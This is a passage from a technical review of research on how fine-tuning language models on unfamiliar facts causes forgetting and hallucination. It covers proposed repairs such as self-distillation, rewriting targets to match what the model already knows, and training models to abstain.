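Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one term for each stored fact, and the score of an answer is what the matrix returns for the subject's key:

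$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Because every fact is in the same matrix, the scores for a question about Milan also include a contribution from every other place, in proportion to how similar that place's key is to Milan's.

Now suppose that SFT takes one training step on a new fact $j$ with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. The step adds another term to the matrix, and the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by

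$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \times \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer directions, each weighted by the probability the model currently gives that answer for the new subject. The last factor, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose a model that knows Milan is in Italy is trained on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. In this invented example, the country directions are at right angles and have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model at first gives Greece 2% and Italy 20% for Bergadena. One training step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.02) = 0.098$ and lowers Italy's by $0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Milan's scores move by 0.7 times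 as much, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by about 0.083. If that lead was 0.5, seven such steps reverse it, and they could come from seven different new Greek towns. If the new name were instead a random identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05, reversing the lead would take 85 steps.

The push from any one fact fades as the model learns it, because Greece's probability for Bergadena approaches 1 and leaves less to correct. But real answer directions are not exactly at right angles, so each new fact also gives small, irregular pushes to the scores of other answers. These don't cancel completely. Their total grows like a random walk, and from it Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate probability of forgetting that depends only on the ratio

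$$R_h = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; m_h}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2$$

The larger $R_h$ is, the less likely the model is to forget the fact. Here $m_h$ is the right answer's original lead over its closest rival, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and $M$ is the number of new facts. The accumulated overlap, $S_h$, is $M$ times the average squared overlap, so doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of new facts. Under this formula, facts with a small lead are the easiest to lose, which fits the larger drop for maybe-known facts.

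The formula is not suited to calculating how much a model will forget. Its derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but in the experiments the answers for up to a million places come from a list of real countries, so many places share one. Inserting the measured similarities directly also gives a wrong prediction. For a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ is at least about 200,000, while for 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points and the names a loss of 10. Presumably much of the 0.45 is similarity that any two pieces of text share and that doesn't affect recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of new facts do more damage.

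### What this means for the behaviour-cloning argument

The name-like and random-identifier experiments did different amounts of damage to known facts, although in both, SFT trained the model to answer questions it had no basis for answering. This is good evidence against behaviour cloning as the main cause of forgetting. If such training alone taught the model to answer known questions carelessly, the damage should have been similar in both experiments.

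These results provide little evidence about guessing on unknown questions, which was the main concern of Schulman and Goldberg. A model trained on a million random identifiers might keep nearly all its old facts and still name a country for any identifier it sees. The multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that guessing learned through behaviour cloning need not harm known facts, because the model they trained to favour B and C did so only on unfamiliar questions.

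The test also doesn't rule out a more specific kind of cloning. Neural networks tend to apply a learned behaviour to inputs that resemble the training examples. If a model learned to name countries without a basis when given name-like places, that habit would also spread to Milan more readily than one learned on random identifiers. The graded test has the same weakness, because the places that overlap more with real cities also look more like them. The shift in the representations of real places supports interference as an explanation, but doesn't show that interference caused all of the wrong answers.

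Gekhman and colleagues had instead interpreted the damage as a sign of learned behaviour, because they found that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions about relations absent from the fine-tuning data. The experiments with invented places used a single relation, so they cannot show whether interference between similar names explains damage to facts about other relations.

### Less attention to the name in the question

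Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a possible explanation of how the damage spreads. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, half for fine-tuning and half for testing, and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned one model on known facts of all four types. For each of four other models, they replaced the known facts of one type, such as majors, with facts about unknown people.

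Accuracy on known facts of the replaced type fell by more than half each time. For birth years it fell from 55% to 25%, and for universities from 44% to 18%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by a few points at most. On a separate test of real facts from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%. The large drops may have occurred partly because the model had only recently learned about the invented people, but Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts, where accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the replaced type and 3% on the others.

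The share of unknown facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole dataset. When some known majors remained in the data, accuracy declined slowly until unknown ones dominated. When Dang and colleagues removed the known majors, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. A mostly familiar dataset can therefore still do harm if all its facts of one kind, such as the side effects of a new class of drugs, are new to the model.

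They looked for the cause in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to predicting the next one. These weights sum to one, so if the person's name receives less, the rest of the question receives more. Training on unknown facts reduced the attention to names in the model's middle and later layers, and the models with the largest reductions also lost the most accuracy. If an unknown person's name doesn't help predict the target, a model may well learn to disregard names. A model that attends less to the name relies more on the form of the question, so it will tend to give a typical answer for that form. This resembles the blind guess in Kang and colleagues' account, which depends on the type of question and not on its subject.

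To test whether the changes in attention caused the loss of accuracy or were only correlated with it, Dang and colleagues also added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the loss of accuracy on facts of the replaced type and on the Wikidata test. It also lowered the accuracy of the model trained only on known facts by about 4%, because such training normally increases attention to names, and the penalty prevents that increase.

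The form of the question also determined where the damage spread. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, and then tested variants about known people:

| Test question, compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
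| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

The third row includes asking whether the birth year is even, which has the opposite meaning but uses nearly the same words. The damage was far greater for variants of this kind than for paraphrases in new words. Damage may reach unrelated facts because questions about different things often have similar wording. Kaplan and colleagues studied another kind of similarity, keeping the question fixed and varying the names.

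A model can also repeat new facts in its answers to other questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and measured how much more probable a key word from each text became in other contexts. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, one model answered that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". This effect, which the paper calls priming, was much weaker for questions on other themes, such as jobs.

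Sun and colleagues could predict before training which key words in a new text would later spread to other contexts, an effect called priming. Words to which the model gave a probability below about one in a thousand in that text later spread, and more probable ones rarely did. This pattern appeared after as few as three exposures to a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. In Google's PaLM 2, priming grew as the model memorized the text, as one would expect if both came from the same update, but in Llama and Gemma the two were not clearly linked. The priming score also measures a change in probability, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model's answer has become wrong.

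### Keeping the old facts while learning new ones

Early stopping and filtering protect old facts by keeping most of the new ones out. Self-distillation, the main repair that Kaplan and colleagues propose, lets the model learn the new facts but limits how far its outputs can move. In their main experiment they first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format. They saved a frozen copy of this model as a teacher, and continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

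$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher},\,t}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta,\,t}\big)$$

The second term measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ at each of $T$ positions, and the weight $\lambda$ sets its strength. The temperature $\tau$ rescales both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and a value below 1 gives the most likely tokens more influence. The term works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, with a lightly fine-tuned copy as the reference model.

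The model can still learn facts the teacher doesn't know. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the loss at a given token is smallest when the model's probabilities are the average of the teacher's probabilities and a distribution that puts 100% on the target. If the teacher gives Greece 2% and Italy 20% for Bergadena, the optimum is 51% for Greece and 10% for Italy. Greece is now the top answer, and the other countries keep their old proportions relative to each other. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Greece towards 100%, and each further step would also shift the model's answer for Milan. Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, for which the optimal probabilities are different.

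They compared self-distillation with several other methods on the same 16,000 training facts. For each rival method that penalizes or restricts changes to the weights, the table gives the best setting they found:

| Method | Old facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
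| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary SFT without unknown facts | 95.8% | none in the data |

With self-distillation, the drop from the 93% peak shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. The method also worked on the two larger models, which kept about 95% of their old facts, compared with 85 to 86% after ordinary SFT. It takes more compute because every training step also has to run the frozen teacher.

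The four methods that act on the weights kept accuracy on old facts at most 5 points higher than ordinary SFT did. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and the next penalty in the table pulls them towards their values in an earlier copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation also pulls weights towards their earlier values, but pulls harder on those it estimates are more important for old knowledge. Strengthening this penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new ones. LoRA freezes the original weights, but the model still scored high on new facts, so freezing alone doesn't stop a model from learning them.

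Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with their associative-memory model. A weight penalty limits the size of an update, but whether an update of a given size changes the model's answer for Milan's country depends on how much the new key overlaps with Milan's. Self-distillation acts on the answer scores, which are what the interference distorts. One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they applied the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the loss of old facts was about 3 points. When they applied it to 76 random tokens, the loss was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary SFT on those data. Competing answers such as Italy and France are usually among the most probable tokens, and a random selection nearly always misses them.

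A teacher saved before any fine-tuning worked worst, probably because it made it harder for the model to learn the question format. A teacher saved after several passes had already forgotten some facts. A larger $\lambda$ preserved more old facts but slowed learning of new ones.

Training only the attention layers kept slightly more of the old facts than self-distillation did, but only because the model learned almost no new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave nearly the same result as ordinary SFT. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller groups of weights, the model generally forgot more old facts when it learned more new ones. Freezing weights is therefore suitable for teaching a format or style when the facts in the targets are incidental. The right weights to freeze may vary with the size of the model. In the 7B and 8B models, training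 all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention layer.

Dang and colleagues propose a repair called KnownPatch, which changes only the order of the data by saving a small number of known facts for the end of training. The model trained first on unknown facts alone and then on known facts that made up 5, 10 or 20% of the total. With 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata test was slightly higher. Mixing the same examples in random order worked much less well, even at 5%. Putting known facts at the end also increased the model's attention to names. Even when these facts included none of a certain type, such as majors, they reduced the damage to known facts of that type, which suggests that they do more than refresh particular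 memories.

KnownPatch takes few resources, but developers need some facts that they are sure the model knows. Its main results come from models trained for three passes, whereas Dang and colleagues used 20 when they wanted a model to learn most of the unknown facts. The test therefore shows that known examples at the end of training can undo damage to old facts, but it is weaker evidence that a model can learn many new facts while keeping the old ones. The tests of self-distillation directly measured both how well models learned new facts and how well they kept old ones.

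Sun and colleagues tried two ways of limiting priming. First, they rewrote surprising texts to lead up to the key word in smaller steps, which reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Llama and Gemma. Second, they discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights. They found this method by accident, after seeing that the largest changes accounted for most of the priming. It reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still remembered the new text. They could not explain why this works.

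### Results on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data contain instructions and longer answers, with facts scattered through them. To see whether the repairs work on such data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured the quality of its answers with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each answer with a reference answer, and its memory with 229 short questions about highly known facts related to the Alpaca data:

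| Model | Answers preferred to the reference | Old facts at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Training attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both repairs preserved more old facts than ordinary SFT. Self-distillation did so with no measurable loss of answer quality, while training only the attention layers lost some of the improvement. Kaplan and colleagues reused the settings from the earlier experiments unchanged, and neither method required identifying which facts in the data were new to the model.

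Ordinary SFT did little damage, leaving accuracy 2.6 points below the base model, or about six of the 229 questions. Kaplan and colleagues emphasize the larger drop of 7.4 points from the highest accuracy that any model reached during training. The model trained with ordinary SFT reached that peak, answering 86.9% correctly after its third pass, then fell to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after the third pass would have preserved more old facts than either repair did by the end. But answer quality scored higher after the fourth pass, so a developer who watched only that score would have stopped too late. The answer-quality scores are based on 200 instructions and vary by 1 to 2 points from run to run, which is enough to account for the apparent advantage of self-distillation over ordinary SFT.

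These experiments used small models. Kaplan and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues mostly analyzed a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with some checks on models of up to 32 billion. Larger models have more dimensions in which to keep subjects apart, and the associative-memory formula implies that they should forget less for the same overlap. The 7B and 8B models did forget somewhat less than the 1.5B model, but this doesn't show how much a frontier model would forget, since developers also train frontier models on far more varied data.

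Nearly all the tests of memory used short questions with a single right answer. They don't measure how often forgotten facts lead to false claims in a biography or medical advice, where a model can leave facts out. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may sometimes damage only the model's ability to recall it.

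## Fitting fine-tuning answers to what the model knows

Self-distillation changes how a model learns from its fine-tuning answers. Developers can also change the answers themselves. In knowledge-aligned SFT, they rewrite each answer to contain only claims the base model already knows. If too little remains, they can replace the answer with "I don't know". Both steps require a test of what the base model knows, and any error in the test ends up in the training data.

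### Testing what a model knows

The most direct way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question several times and count the right answers. Kang and colleagues did this with 12 answers per question, and SLiCK also varies the solved examples in the prompt. The result depends on how many right answers the developer requires. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers and counted a question as known if at least one was right. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of counting as known ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Kang and colleagues required half the answers to be right, so such a question would almost never count as known.

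Counting right answers requires an answer key. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, also tried a test without one. They asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed, using the entropy

$$u = -\sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\,\ln p(a \mid q)$$

where $p(a \mid q)$ is the share of the answers to question $q$ that gave answer $a$. Ten identical answers score 0, an even split between two answers scores 0.69, and ten different answers score 2.3. Zhang and colleagues labelled the half of the questions with the highest scores as uncertain. This detects guessing, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0.

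Token probabilities provide a test that takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to answer repeatedly. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) scored claims with claim-conditioned probability, a measure of uncertainty based on the probabilities that the model gives to a claim's tokens. Even with the best possible cut-off, the measure separated true claims from false ones with a balanced accuracy of only about 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims passed. Some errors are to be expected, because a model can be confident of something false.

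A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the missing name and either asked it to continue or added a question after the text. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's eight answers to either prompt were right. They counted it as known if the model met the same threshold on four questions without the text. Two asked for the club and two for the band, in different wordings.

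GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they answered without first writing out a chain of reasoning ("thinking"), they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Thinking reduced the failures to 11–12%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because an encoded fact has to pass only one of two tests and a known fact has to pass all four. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions that followed the order of the original text but 74% on reversed questions.

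Rewording a question did not significantly change the models' overall performance, but reversing it usually did. In multiple-choice tests, however, the models recognized the right answer to reversed questions about as often as to the originals, or more often. Recall also depended on how well known a subject was. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages, but could recall only 63.3% of these without thinking. For the most-read fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

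These results make it harder to decide which facts are safe to put in a target. If a model has stored the name of the Boardwalk club but can't produce it when asked, training on the name might improve its recall, which Calderon and colleagues consider a promising use of post-training. The training might also teach the model to name a club without recalling the fact, as in Schulman's "Solo" example. A test that asks questions would classify the fact as unknown, but one based on token probabilities might classify it as known, because the surrounding text helps the model recall the name.

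Small models still fail to encode many facts. In the same tests, Gemma 3 1B lacked 85% of the facts and Gemma 3 27B lacked 23%. Most of the fine-tuning experiments described below used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest way to avoid unknown facts is to let the base model write the targets. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tried this with biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write one set of training biographies from memory and another with the help of a search system. The search system raised the share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and asked it for new biographies without search:

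| Source of the training biographies | Supported claims after SFT | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| The model with search | 35.7% | 23.7 |

The model trained on the more accurate targets was less accurate. The difference is only about two points on 183 test biographies, but it is in the direction expected from the behaviour-cloning argument. Both models scored below the base model's 39.1%, so training on the model's own answers avoided only some of the loss in accuracy.

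FLAME applies the idea to general instructions. A fine-tuned model first classifies whether an instruction needs a factual answer. If it doesn't, as with a request for a story, the human answer remains the training target. If it does, the base model is given five similar instructions with their human answers and then generates ten answers of its own. These become the targets without being checked for accuracy.

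With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset, the FActScore for biographies was 49.5 after this training and 44.7 after ordinary SFT. The average biography had 19.9 correct claims instead of 21.1, and 19.5 wrong ones instead of 26.8. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge chose the new model's answers 51.2% of the time. This fell to 48.1% when Lin and colleagues used the base model's answers for every instruction, so the human answers are worth keeping where facts don't matter. On one of two further sets of factual questions, the FActScore stayed about the same (54.2 against 54.4).

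### Removing claims the model is unsure of

Replacing a whole human answer also discards the parts that the model knew. Wu and colleagues instead edited the human answers. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into atomic claims and scored each claim by claim-conditioned probability. They dropped the most uncertain quarter of all claims and had GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer. The method removes a quarter of the claims however much the model knows.

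They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with a dataset of long human answers full of specialist detail. As they increased the share of the original data used in training from 10% to 100%, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. On WildHalu, a test that asks about people, places, products and other entities, it fell from 82.2% to 73.8%. When they removed the uncertain claims, adding data made the model more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge told to ignore whether the answers were true found them less helpful.

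To keep the detail, Wu and colleagues proposed UNIT, which leaves the answer intact and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. The trained models could partly predict which claims would score as uncertain. They were much worse at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy of 50.5% to 54.7%. A reader who relied on these lists would miss many errors and doubt many true statements.

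### Checking claims against evidence or recall

*Stick to What You Know* introduces two more ways of rewriting targets. Evidence Rewrite starts, like FLAME, with the base model's own answer to a factual prompt. The model first expands the answer, since the next steps shorten it. GPT-4o mini then splits it into claims, compares each one with Wikipedia passages and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, the target becomes an abstention.

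Recall Rewrite starts with the human answer and doesn't look up any evidence. It has five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims. Opinions and inferences from the prompt need no stored knowledge, so they stay.
2. For every other claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers according to whether it entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
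5. GPT-5 mini removes the claims that fail the rule below and rewrites the answer, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The model knows the claim if

$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must produce the claim at least once, and at most two may produce a contradiction. Requiring two questions reduces the risk that a single question gives away the answer. The limit of two contradicted questions allows for open questions with several right answers. The rule is fairly lenient, since two supporting answers out of ten can be enough.

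One prompt asks what dark matter is. The human answer describes it as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field, and says it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. GPT-5 mini found eight claims that need knowledge. Seven passed, each with at least eight supporting answers. To test the 85% figure, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, including one that asked what percentage of the universe's matter is dark. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered 27% all ten times. None of the five questions produced the claim and all of them produced contradictions, so the claim failed both conditions. The rewritten target keeps only the first sentence of the human answer.

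The deleted claim is true. The 27% figure is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the model had apparently used a correct number to answer the wrong question. An entropy test would have classified this question as certain because all ten answers agreed.

The method can also misjudge a claim. Another human answer says that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year nine times out of ten, but the questions also asked for the city, and the model named the wrong city for three of them. That put the claim one contradiction over the limit, so the method removed it. In the whole dataset, Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of 39,853 knowledge claims, or about 21%. For 1,575 of the removed claims, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few entailed it. The method turned 302 of 3,467 answers into abstentions. The whole process cost about $44 in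 GPT-5 mini fees.

### How the rewritten targets compare

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version of the Open Assistant data. They then asked each model about 500 entities from WildHalu and 500 people with Wikipedia pages:

| Targets | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: FActScore |
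|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (ordinary SFT) | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Uncertain claims removed (Wu and colleagues) | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

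FLAME did no better than ordinary SFT here, unlike in Lin and colleagues' 2024 study. Model size is a likely reason, because Qwen3 4B is far smaller than Llama 2 70B and its own answers, which FLAME trains on unchecked, probably contain more errors. The results for Evidence Rewrite support this explanation. Without its expansion step, Evidence Rewrite is much like FLAME with a fact-check added, and its supported share was still 79.2% on WildHalu and 37.8% on biographies. The two studies also differ in other ways, including how they checked claims, so model size may not be the only reason.

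Removing uncertain claims preserved the most information. The model made about as many supported claims as after ordinary SFT, but based on the percentages, its unsupported claims about people fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. This is a surprisingly good result for a measure that separates true from false claims so poorly. Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims to about 2,000 but also halved the supported ones.

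The biography FActScore overstates the benefit of Recall Rewrite because the study counts an abstention as a fully supported answer. The model abstained on 252 of the 500 biographies, which contributes 50.4 of the 76.4 points. The 248 biographies it wrote contribute the other 26.0, so their average score is $26.0/0.496$, or 52.4. The same calculation for ordinary SFT, with four abstentions, gives 33.6. The gain on written biographies is therefore 18.8 points, compared with the reported 42.3, and more than half of the reported gain comes from counting abstentions as fully supported.

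Even 18.8 points overstates the gain, because the model tended to abstain on obscure people, which left it with easier ones. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from 48.5% to 56.3%, a gain of about 8 points. The same comparison on WildHalu gives a gain of about 5 points.

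The abstentions on biographies were still well chosen. For 224 of those 252 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom that model described as a Swedish singer. Judging by the totals, abstaining avoided about 5,100 false claims but also lost about 1,400 true ones.

These comparisons change several things at once, including the length of the targets and the number of abstentions among them. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, the researchers built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. They varied only which of the knowledge claims they kept in the answers:

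| Known share of knowledge claims in the answers | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that unknown claims in targets cause hallucination. But the supported share barely differs between the 50% and 0% sets, so the harm isn't proportional to the amount of unknown material. In the original human answers, about 79% of the knowledge claims were known, and ordinary SFT on those answers did no better than the 50% and 0% sets. Nearly all the unknown claims may have to be removed before the model improves much, but the experiment has no set between 50% and 100% to test this directly.

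All three sets contained the same number of abstentions, yet the models abstained on 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment suggests why. If the answers contain only known claims, a model can learn to answer when it knows something and abstain when it doesn't. Adding unknown claims makes this pattern much harder to learn, because the model then sees both answers and abstentions for things it doesn't know. Answers were somewhat shorter on average in the 50% and 0% sets, which the researchers could not avoid because unknown claims are rarer.

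The number of abstentions in the training data also matters. When the researchers kept the Recall Rewrite rule but cut the abstentions from 302 to 100, the model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. Removing uncertain claims gave a slightly higher share, 45.1%, so Recall Rewrite's advantage over that simpler method on biographies depends on its abstention targets. On WildHalu, the version with 100 abstentions kept a small lead, with 82.8% against 81.2%.

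With 100 abstentions in every set, stricter rules generally gave fewer but more reliable claims:

| Rule for keeping a claim | Knowledge claims kept | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 79.4% | 6,006 | 82.8% | 43.9% |
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7% | 6,877 | 80.5% | 43.2% |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 5,312 | 84.3% | 49.3% |
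| Three questions with both answers entailing the claim | 53.6% | 5,206 | 82.3% | 49.8% |

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Rewriting suits long answers. For short questions, developers can train the model to express uncertainty on the ones it gets wrong. In R-Tuning, the base model answers each training question once. The fine-tuning target is the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model therefore still learns to produce answers it didn't know, and a developer has to use its stated certainty to decide whether to show each answer.

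Zhang and colleagues evaluated R-Tuning by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They trained on half the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tested on the other half. LLaMA 13B scored 77.4% with R-Tuning and 67.4% with ordinary SFT. On new subjects in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it scored 77.3% with R-Tuning and 64.1% with SFT. R-Tuning didn't always help. LLaMA 7B scored lower with it on new ParaRel subjects (74.6% against 78.1%), and a 3B model scored close to 25% on MMLU with either method. The version of R-Tuning that labels questions by entropy generally scored higher than the one that uses the answer key.

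Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B to abstain when it doesn't know an answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several kinds of training targets. The simplest target is one of the model's correct answers if at least one of the ten was right, and an abstention otherwise. A second adds a statement of confidence to the correct answer. A third uses all ten samples as separate training examples and replaces each wrong answer with an abstention, so a question the model gets right seven times in ten appears with seven answers and three abstentions.

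They measured two kinds of abstention. Prudence is how often the model abstains on questions that it failed before training and still doesn't answer correctly. Over-abstention is how often it abstains on questions that it answered correctly before training.

| Training | Prudence | Over-abstention | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers to all questions | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
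| None, but the prompt permits abstaining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Abstentions for unknown questions | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with stated confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten samples per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

For every 100 questions, the ten-sample method avoids up to 18 wrong answers and makes the model abstain on about 12 that it used to get right. If a correct answer earns one point, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer costs more than about two-thirds of a point. (The accuracy column falls by less than 12 points partly because it gives credit for a correct answer that comes with an expression of doubt.)

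Yang and colleagues also tested how training on unknown facts affects known ones, using 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly. After the model was trained on correct answers to all 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known, its accuracy on this test fell to 87.7%. When abstentions replaced the unknown answers in training, accuracy was 95.9%. This matches the forgetting that both Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues observed when a model learns new facts.

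All these methods sort the data before training begins. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose Seal, which lets the model do some of the sorting during training. Seal adds a special rejection token, and when a target token doesn't fit the model's knowledge, the model can put probability on the rejection token instead of learning to give the target a high probability. This weakens the incentive to guess that the ordinary SFT loss creates. When the trained model generates text, a modified decoding method uses the rejection token's probability to penalize uncertain words. Huang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on six sets of short and long questions with three models of different sizes.

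### Why abstention carries over to new questions

To check whether their model had only memorized which training questions to decline, Yang and colleagues asked it 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have known about. Abstention carried over to these questions in both versions of the model, although they had trained only on trivia. The version with simple abstention targets declined 34% of the questions, and the ten-sample version declined 86%.

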